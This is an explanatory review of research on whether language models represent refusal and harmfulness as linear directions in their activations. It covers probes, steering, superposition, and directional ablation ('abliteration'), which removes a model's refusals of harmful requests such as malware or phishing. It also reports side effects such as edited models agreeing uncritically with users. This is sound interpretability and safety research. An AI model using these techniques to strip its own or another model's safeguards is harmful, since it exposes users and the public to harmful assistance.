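# How well linear directions describe refusal and harmfulness in language models

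## What it means to say that refusal or harm is represented linearly

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. Researchers have tested it in language models for sentiment, truthfulness, grammatical gender and many other concepts. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Refusal became a standard example of the hypothesis in 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction from the activations of each of 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Harmfulness may have its own direction, since a model may represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse.

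Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if the hypothesis is true, people could interpret and control models with ordinary linear algebra. But "refusal is linear" can mean that a linear formula can detect refusal from the model's activations, that a linear edit to the activations changes refusal, or that a single direction fully accounts for it. These claims need different evidence.

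### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Both steps add their output to what is already there:

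x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, an activation of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

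A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 activations in a 32-layer model, and they do not all hold the same information. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the third word of a request cannot reflect the tenth. Chat models wrap each request in a template that puts a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from those tokens, where the model has already processed the whole request. The choice of token can determine which concept a researcher finds. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it.

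### Reading, adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. A researcher runs the model on harmful prompts, averages the activations at a chosen layer and token, does the same for harmless prompts, and computes

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The vector r is called the difference-in-means direction. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 prompts of each kind. The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector with the same direction.

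Three operations recur throughout the literature:

- Reading. A linear probe computes the score w·x + b. The term w·x multiplies the entries of w and x pair by pair and sums the results, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score means "harmful". Usually the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, though r can also serve as w.
- Adding. The edit x + αr pushes the activation along r with strength α, and a negative α pushes it back. Changing a model's behaviour by such edits is called steering.
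- Removing. For r of length one, x·r measures how far x extends along r, and x − (x·r)r subtracts exactly that much. This is directional ablation.

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the mean activation was (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the unit direction is r = (1, 0). A new prompt has the activation (2.5, 0.7).

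Suppose a prompt's activation is x = (2.5, 0.7) and the direction is r = (1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 has its threshold midway between the two means. It gives x a score of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and labels the prompt harmful. Adding αr with α = 1 moves x to (3.5, 0.7). With α = −1, x moves to (1.5, 0.7), where the score is −0.5 and the probe labels the prompt harmless. Ablation removes the component of x along r. Since x·r = 2.5, the result is (2.5, 0.7) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.7).

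The second entry stays at 0.7, so ablation does not remove anything the model stores only there. Ablation also overshoots, because it sets the first entry to 0, while the harmless mean has a first entry of 1. Deleting the component along r is the same as making a prompt look harmless only if harmless prompts have a component of zero along r.

The probe is also not unique. The weights (1, 1) with b = −3 also separate the two means, with scores of 1 and −1, and give the new point a score of 0.2. A probe only has to put the examples on the correct sides of a boundary, whereas r records how the averages differ. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The toy case supports this. If we rewrite every activation (p, q) as (p,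 p + q), which loses no information, the means become (3, 4) and (1, 2), and their difference becomes (2, 2). The probe (1, 0) with b = −2 still gives every prompt its old score. The probe and the difference vector pointed the same way before this change of coordinates, but now they are 45 degrees apart. Measuring the angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore assumes that the model's own coordinates are the right ones for measuring angles.

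Yao and colleagues find a similar shift inside the 2024 refusal experiment, which added the difference-in-means vector at full length but scaled it to length one before removing it. Both edits are legitimate, but adding the vector tests a displacement of a particular size, while removing it tests a line, which has no size. The 2024 paper reports both as evidence for one "refusal direction".

### Forms of the hypothesis

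The idea goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google Scholar showed two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

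Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished two forms of the hypothesis in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. The weak form is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. The strong form is that they represent all, or the vast majority, this way. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about the rest. For example, a network might move chess knights legally using a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any direction that represents the rule. Smith later commented that the post should have been more confident.

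The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week. How damaging they are depends on what "linear" means. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguishes the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and become more intense when scaled up. A two-dimensional feature can still behave linearly in this sense. Olah considers linear behavior the more fundamental property, because most interpretability methods would still work if some features had more than one dimension.

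Neither form is much help in deciding whether refusal is a direction. The strong form would make this very likely, but the strong form is itself doubtful. The weak form covers only some concepts, so it implies nothing about any particular one. It is also very hard to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers.

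Park and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, by what a researcher can do with the representation:

- In the subspace version, pairs that differ only in the concept all differ along one shared line, as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" do.
- In the measurement version, a linear probe gives the probability that the concept is present.
- In the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

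They then prove that the three versions connect at the model's output. There, the model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next word as a vector γ, and a word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the difference between the two word vectors is a linear probe for gender. Adding a vector v to λ changes those log-odds by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If v has a positive dot product with the gender difference and a zero dot product with the difference between, say, English and French words, adding it shifts gender without shifting language.

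Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B and found that word pairs lined up along a common direction for all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts. When they gave the model the opening "Long live the" and added the gender vector with increasing strength, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

The proof as it stands does not apply to refusal. It covers only the last layer, and it requires pairs of words that differ only in the concept. No such pair exists for "this request is harmful", and researchers usually take refusal directions from earlier layers. One study that Lee and colleagues cite, which covered refusal and several other behaviours, found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

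### Causal and representational linearity

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) distinguish two senses in which refusal might be linear. It is causally linear if ablating a single direction meaningfully changes behaviour, and representationally linear if one main direction summarises the activations well. They tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis.

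For refusals of harmful requests, both senses held. Ablation cut the refusal rate from 65% to 20%, and one direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions computed separately for each task. For over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, the paper reports that neither sense held. The causal part of that conclusion is debatable, because the same ablation cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, which most people would call a meaningful change. But the ablation wasn't selective, since it reduced correct refusals by 45 percentage points and over-refusals by 30. The ablated direction was also computed from harmful requests, so this test doesn't show whether over-refusal has a separate direction that controls it. The samples were also small, with 48 over-refusals and 75 refusals of harmful requests, and each evaluation was run only once.

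Linear probes and steering can both work even when no single direction describes how harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found geometrically distinct directions for different categories of refusal, yet steering along any of them traded refusal against over-refusal in nearly the same way. Two dimensions are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the harmless mean stays at (1, 1), requests about violence are at (3, 1), requests about fraud are at (1, 3), and later layers refuse whenever the two entries sum to more than 3. The violence direction is (2, 0) and the fraud direction is (0, 2), at right angles. Adding either one to a harmless prompt raises the sum from 2 to 4, so the model refuses. Subtracting the violence direction from a fraud request lowers the sum from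 4 to 2, so the model complies. A probe with weights (1, 1) and b = −3 still separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

The opposite case arises if the means are again (3, 1) and (1, 1) but later layers use only the second entry. The first entry then separates harmful from harmless prompts, and one direction accounts for the whole difference between the means, but editing it has no effect. Lee and colleagues call this the gap between the formation of a representation and its use. An intervention is needed to test use, because probes test only formation.

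In real models, it is easy to miss the difference between what a probe can detect and what the model uses, because a probe can succeed by picking up superficial differences between prompts. A probe that Maskey and colleagues trained to tell over-refusals from harmful refusals was close to perfect from the first layer. They suspect that it picked up vocabulary, since the two kinds of prompt use different words and come from different datasets. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether later layers base a refusal on that difference.

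### Why the details belong in the claim

Whether a representation counts as linear depends on the exact question, as work on the board game Othello shows most clearly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves, with no description of the board. They could recover the state of the board from the model's activations well with nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, but only poorly with linear probes. This suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

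In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black, white or empty. The figures below are the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly at four of the model's eight layers, which are numbered from 0.

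| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square scores 61.8%, and the linear black/white probe started out barely better. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, which explains the low score. Labeling discs as the player's own or the opponent's also suits the task better, because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player to move, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes.

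The same algebra shows that a probe's success depends on the dataset. If the test includes only positions with black to move, t is constant and "mine" always means "black", so a linear black/white probe must do as well as the mine/yours probe.

The new labels also passed a causal test. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc in the model's internal board, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position after the edit, compared with 2.72 without it and 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear method. This test matters because a researcher who keeps redefining a concept until a linear probe works will eventually find something linear. Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

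Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it names the model, the place in the model (including the layer and token position), the feature and the dataset. Their definition also requires an error tolerance. A feature is linearly represented at that place if some linear map predicts it from the activations with an average error below the tolerance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate question, which has to be tested with an intervention. Changing any one of these items can change the results a great deal. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the problems on one test of analogies like the king and queen one, but under 30% on a larger test.

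For refusal, the feature is the item that researchers examine least often. Arditi and colleagues averaged over harmful and harmless instructions and called the result a refusal direction. Maskey and colleagues averaged over harmful requests that the model had refused and benign ones that it had answered. When a model refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything harmless, the two sets of labels are almost the same, and so are the directions. To find out whether such a direction tracks harm or refusal, a researcher needs prompts on which the two labels disagree, namely harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

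## Theory: what a working direction does and does not prove

A linear probe or a steering vector can work for reasons other than the one the researcher assumes. Some of those reasons follow from linear algebra alone, so they apply to any concept, including refusal. The first difficulty is that a language model probably represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

### Superposition

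In a 4,096-dimensional space, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that as directions, some of the directions must overlap. This is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Two equations describe their set-up, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) presents it:

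x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The list f holds the values of M features. The matrix W compresses it into N numbers, with N smaller than M, and Wᵀ expands the result back into M estimates. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make f′ as close to f as possible.

The network can represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns the two negative readings into 0. If two features are active at once, the reading for each is only ½. The arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. Trained toy networks learned triangles like this one, as well as pentagons and tetrahedrons, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

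### Storing a feature and reading it out

*Toy Models of Superposition* treated linear storage as enough to make a feature easy for the next layer to read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims:

- Linear representation: the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i.
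- Linear accessibility: each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ, and bᵢ·x equals zᵢ to within a small error ε.

Garg and colleagues then asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features if at most k of them are active at once. A classical result shows that d of order k log(m/k) is enough with nonlinear decoding, where the decoder searches for the smallest set of feature values that would reproduce the activation. For linear decoding, they proved that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough.

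The total number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so squaring it just doubles k² log m. A layer can therefore hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions, even with linear decoding. The number of features active at once, k, matters much more. Doubling it roughly doubles the width needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples the width needed for linear decoding.

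The square comes from adding up small errors. A probe's reading is

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features

With up to k features active, each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ must be at most about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. Setting 1/√d equal to ε/k gives d = k²/ε², and the factor log m allows for the worst pair among all m features. The lower bound shows that no other choice of vectors does much better. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to each probe does not help much either.

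These bounds cover every combination of k active features. A real model only has to do well on the combinations that occur in text, so it may need fewer dimensions. However, computing with features can take more dimensions than storing them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

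A linear probe for refusal could fail even if the model stores refusal as a direction, because too many other features may be active in that layer for the probe to isolate it. A failed probe therefore does not show that the model stores refusal nonlinearly.

The direction a model adds to its activation to represent a concept can also differ from the direction a probe uses to read that concept. For accurate readings, each feature's vector must be nearly at right angles to the other features' probes, but the feature vectors can point in similar directions. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its activation when a request is harmful and (1, 1) when it is going to refuse. These vectors are only 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) still reads harmfulness perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). The probe (0, 1) reads refusal perfectly, because its dot product is 0 with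 (1, 0) and 1 with (1, 1).

In this example the harmfulness probe is also 45 degrees away from the harmfulness vector. Garg and colleagues constructed extreme cases in which a feature's probe is almost at right angles to its vector, while all the feature vectors point in nearly the same direction. They also proved that this cannot happen if every vector and probe has a length close to 1. Without such a limit on length, a small angle between two vectors does not show that they represent the same concept.

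### Why steering does not single out one vector

Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that a vector is the model's own representation of a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it cannot show this, because many different vectors steer equally well. Their proof uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation:

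1. Adding αv to the activation changes the output by about αJv.
2. Suppose some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0.
3. Adding α(v + v₀) changes the output by αJv + αJv₀, which equals αJv.
4. So v and v + v₀ act alike, as does v plus any multiple of v₀.

Suppose a model has three activation entries and one output, and J = (1, 0, 0). The vectors v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 5, 0) both raise the output by 1. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between v and v′ is 1/√26, or about 0.2. The vector (1, −5, 0) also raises the output by 1, although its cosine with v′ is about −0.92.

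A difference-in-means vector is uniquely determined by the activations used to compute it, but it includes every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. Successful steering does not show which part of the vector changed the model's behavior.

The proof covers adding a vector, but ablating the same two vectors can give different outputs. Let x = (2, 3, 0), so the output is 2. Ablating along v leaves (0, 3, 0), so the output falls to 0. Ablating along v′ leaves about (1.35, −0.27, 0), so the output falls only to 1.35. The 5 in v′ changes how much ablation removes, even though it has no effect on the output when v′ is added. Researchers who both add and ablate a refusal direction therefore learn more about it than those who only add it.

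The proof also holds only for small edits, and its error grows with the square of α. J changes from prompt to prompt too. If J were (1, 0.2, 0) for another prompt, v would raise the output by 1 and v′ would raise it by 2. Two vectors are interchangeable only if their difference has no effect on any prompt, and such a difference may not exist. A typical model has tens of thousands of outputs and only a few thousand activation entries, so J need not have an exact null space (nonzero vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and found no direction that left all the later components unaffected. In practice, then, the question is whether some directions have much weaker effects than others.

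### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They steered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not refusal. For each trait they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, added it at the middle layer, and used separate classifiers to score the trait in the model's replies.

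They then added to v a random unit vector perpendicular to it. They compared the replies using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Across ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

This is weak evidence, because a small addition to a large vector may change little anyway. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees. The replies would then be similar even if every direction in the model affected the output equally.

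An appendix to the paper contains a harder test, which uses perpendicular vectors as long as v and measures how far the model's raw scores for the next token move. These vectors clearly affected the output. In Llama, adding the perpendicular vector on top of v moved the scores 54% to 84% as far as v itself had, depending on the trait. In Qwen, the range was 85% to 105%.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison: replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further than adding the perpendicular vector did. This would be expected from geometry alone, because a random vector in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v. Replacing v with it shifts the activation by √2 times the length of v, while adding a perpendicular vector shifts it by only one length. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio of the effect of adding to the effect of replacing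 would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios ran from 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and from 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. The lower ratios for Llama are as expected if v has a stronger effect than a random vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space has a similar weakness. They measured how activations varied over 200 prompts and found that Llama's varied noticeably along only about 60 directions. But 200 points can differ along at most 199 directions, so they would have found no variation in at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, however the model worked. Editing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions they found match the null space of J.

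They also compared two ways of extracting a vector: the difference in means and the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. This time the vectors differed substantially, with cosines from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's d between their effects stayed below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. This fits the non-identifiability argument much better than the random additions do. However, two vectors that barely change a trait will also have similar effects, so the strength of the result depends on evidence that both vectors moved the trait well away from its unsteered level.

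Joad and colleagues found that geometrically distinct directions steer refusal in nearly the same way, and other researchers have used optimisation to find cones of refusal directions. These findings are the closest evidence for refusal itself.

### Edits that open an unused pathway

An edit can change behaviour exactly as intended without revealing how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues showed this for activation patching along a direction v, in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces one activation's component along v with the other's.

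Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

On inputs 1 and 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from the run on 5 into the run on 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The size of the patch depends on how the inputs differ in the disconnected unit, and the patch changes the output through the dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

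They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the right next word is "Mary". They searched the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along the best direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. That layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire hidden layer slightly increased the preference for the right name.

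A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the relevant attention heads, the reduction was still 127.5%. The original direction's cosine with the direction those heads were most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream because all the information at a token position has to pass through it.

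Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effect as an ordinary fact about the geometry of distributed representations. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that several components usually share a task, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the prediction.

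Wu and colleagues also show that the test can reject the true direction. They remove the part of (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the copying network's output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. But if the remainder is rescaled to length one, as in the original method, patching along it moves the output to 5. The remainder of the illusory direction does the same, because the two remainders are parallel. The copying network, with only one output, is too small for this test to distinguish a real pathway from an illusory one.

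Refusal experiments mostly edit the residual stream, which reduces this risk. Using a difference-in-means vector reduces it somewhat further, because the vector follows a difference that real prompts produce, whereas an optimiser can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. But adding a large enough multiple of any vector can still produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. To show that the model uses a refusal direction, researchers also need to find which components write to it and which later components respond to it.

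### The danger of unrestricted nonlinear maps

Nonlinear methods can also go wrong, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper studies causal abstraction, in which a researcher tries to match a network's activations to the variables of a simple algorithm. The match is good if editing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding edit in the network always lead to the same answer.

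They prove that if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for a task, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- every possible output can result from some activation, at every layer;
- the order of the algorithm's steps fits the network's layers;
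- the network solves the task.

The proof's main idea is that an activation identifies its input if every input produces a different activation. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map computes the answer itself, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

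The experiments also covered networks that cannot solve the task, which the theorem does not. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, nonlinear maps matched an algorithm to untrained, randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

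The nonlinear maps, however, had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in the sentences used to fit them. This suggests that the maps had memorised details of particular names.

These results give researchers a reason to limit themselves to linear methods, but they do not show that models store concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues say their intuition favours the linear hypothesis here, but they cannot justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the model performed the task, so restricting the map to linear functions does not entirely remove the problem. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

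The same caution applies to claims that refusal is nonlinear. A flexible nonlinear probe or edit may outperform a linear one simply because it can fit more complex patterns. Its better performance is evidence about the model only if its complexity is limited and it is tested on kinds of prompts it was not fitted to.

### Which changes of coordinates a claim allows

Even a purely linear claim depends on which descriptions of the activations count as equivalent. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should state this in the hypothesis by naming a group of allowed transformations, which is a set of reversible coordinate changes that includes every combination of its members. A claim about the representation should remain true after any of these changes.

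They compare three groups. In the formulas below, h is an activation, A is any invertible matrix, Q is a rotation or reflection, s is a positive number and t is a fixed shift.

| Group | Allowed change | What stays the same | A refusal claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | Ah + t | Number of dimensions, and which directions lie in a shared subspace | How many dimensions a set of refusal directions spans |
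| Similarity | sQh + t | Also angles and cosines | How far apart the harmfulness and refusal directions are |
| Isometry | Qh + t | Also lengths and distances | How long a vector must be to cause refusal |

A claim is stronger if it remains true under a larger group of coordinate changes. Two refusal directions that are not parallel stay that way however we stretch the coordinates, so saying they are not parallel is an affine claim. Saying their cosine is 0.2 is a weaker claim, because stretching can change the cosine. In the earlier example, v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 5, 0) had a cosine of 0.2, and the second entry had no effect on the output. Dividing the second entry of every vector by 100 loses no information and leaves J unchanged, but it raises the cosine above 0.99.

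Directional ablation also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it uses right angles to decide what to remove. In the toy case that introduced ablation, (2.5, 0.7) became (0, 0.7). If we instead rewrite every activation (p, q) as (p, p + q), ablate the same direction in the new coordinates, and then convert back, the result is (−0.35, 0.7).

A near-zero cosine between two directions does not show that the model has learned to separate them, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.016 above or below zero. Lee and colleagues raise this point against Park and colleagues' finding that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions.

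The architecture sometimes determines which changes of coordinates a claim must hold under. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves each dot product unchanged, so the model computes the same function, but the angles between keys change. Those angles are therefore a property of the particular weights, not of the function the model computes. This change does not alter the residual stream, so the objection does not apply to comparisons of refusal directions there.

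Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one actual set of weights and that the angles between its directions are facts about that model. But these facts may hold only for a single training run. Before attributing an angle to anything more general, a researcher would have to show that it stays stable when the model is retrained from a different random start.

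## Removing or adding a single direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful prompts, such as requests for computer viruses and phishing scams, from collections that safety researchers use to test refusal. They took harmless prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college".

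### The 2024 experiments

Each combination of layer and template token after the request gives its own difference-in-means vector, so Llama-3 8B had 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 64 further prompts. They considered only directions that caused refusal when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts when removed, and chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot".

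They then removed the chosen direction while the model answered 100 new harmful requests, and added it while the model answered 100 new harmless ones. They checked whether each reply contained a stock refusal phrase like "I'm sorry", and whether Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled it safe. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share labeled safe from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction removed explained that it is round.

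Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests, but the effect was stronger in some than in others. On the prompts used to choose the direction, the average log-odds that a reply would open with a refusal were 7.7 in Llama-3 8B (a probability of over 99.9%) and 0.13 in Llama-3 70B (about 53%).

Removing the direction had little effect on general benchmarks, where scores fell by less than one percentage point on average. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models.

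Because the vectors were selected for passing both tests, these results show that each model has at least one such vector, but not that any difference between harmful and harmless activations would work. Arditi and colleagues call the paper an "existence proof". They also warn that the results might not extend to larger or proprietary models, and that every measure they used to assess the coherence of replies is flawed.

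### What later work confirmed and revised

The two basic effects have held up well. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses them as a sanity check on directions taken from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found them in models with quite different architectures, such as Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. They also mapped a refusal direction from one model into another model's activation space and removed it there. In all six transfers, this weakened refusal about as much as removing the second model's own direction. Removing a random direction sent through the same map had a far smaller effect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and concluded that refusal had not become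 uniformly harder to remove.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal, so the direction described in the 2024 account is not unique.

The side effects were also larger than the first benchmarks suggested. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) measured them in three models on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores barely changed, as in the 2024 tests, but the edited models more often agreed with users uncritically and tried to prolong conversations. Accuracy on everyday moral questions fell sharply in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly at all in Qwen-2.5-7B. The 2024 benchmarks mostly covered knowledge and reasoning, which the edit affects least.

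### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Ablation tests whether it is necessary. If the model stops refusing once the direction is removed, refusal depended on something in that component. To test whether the direction is sufficient, it is added while the model processes a harmless prompt. If the model then refuses, the added vector was enough to cause the refusal.

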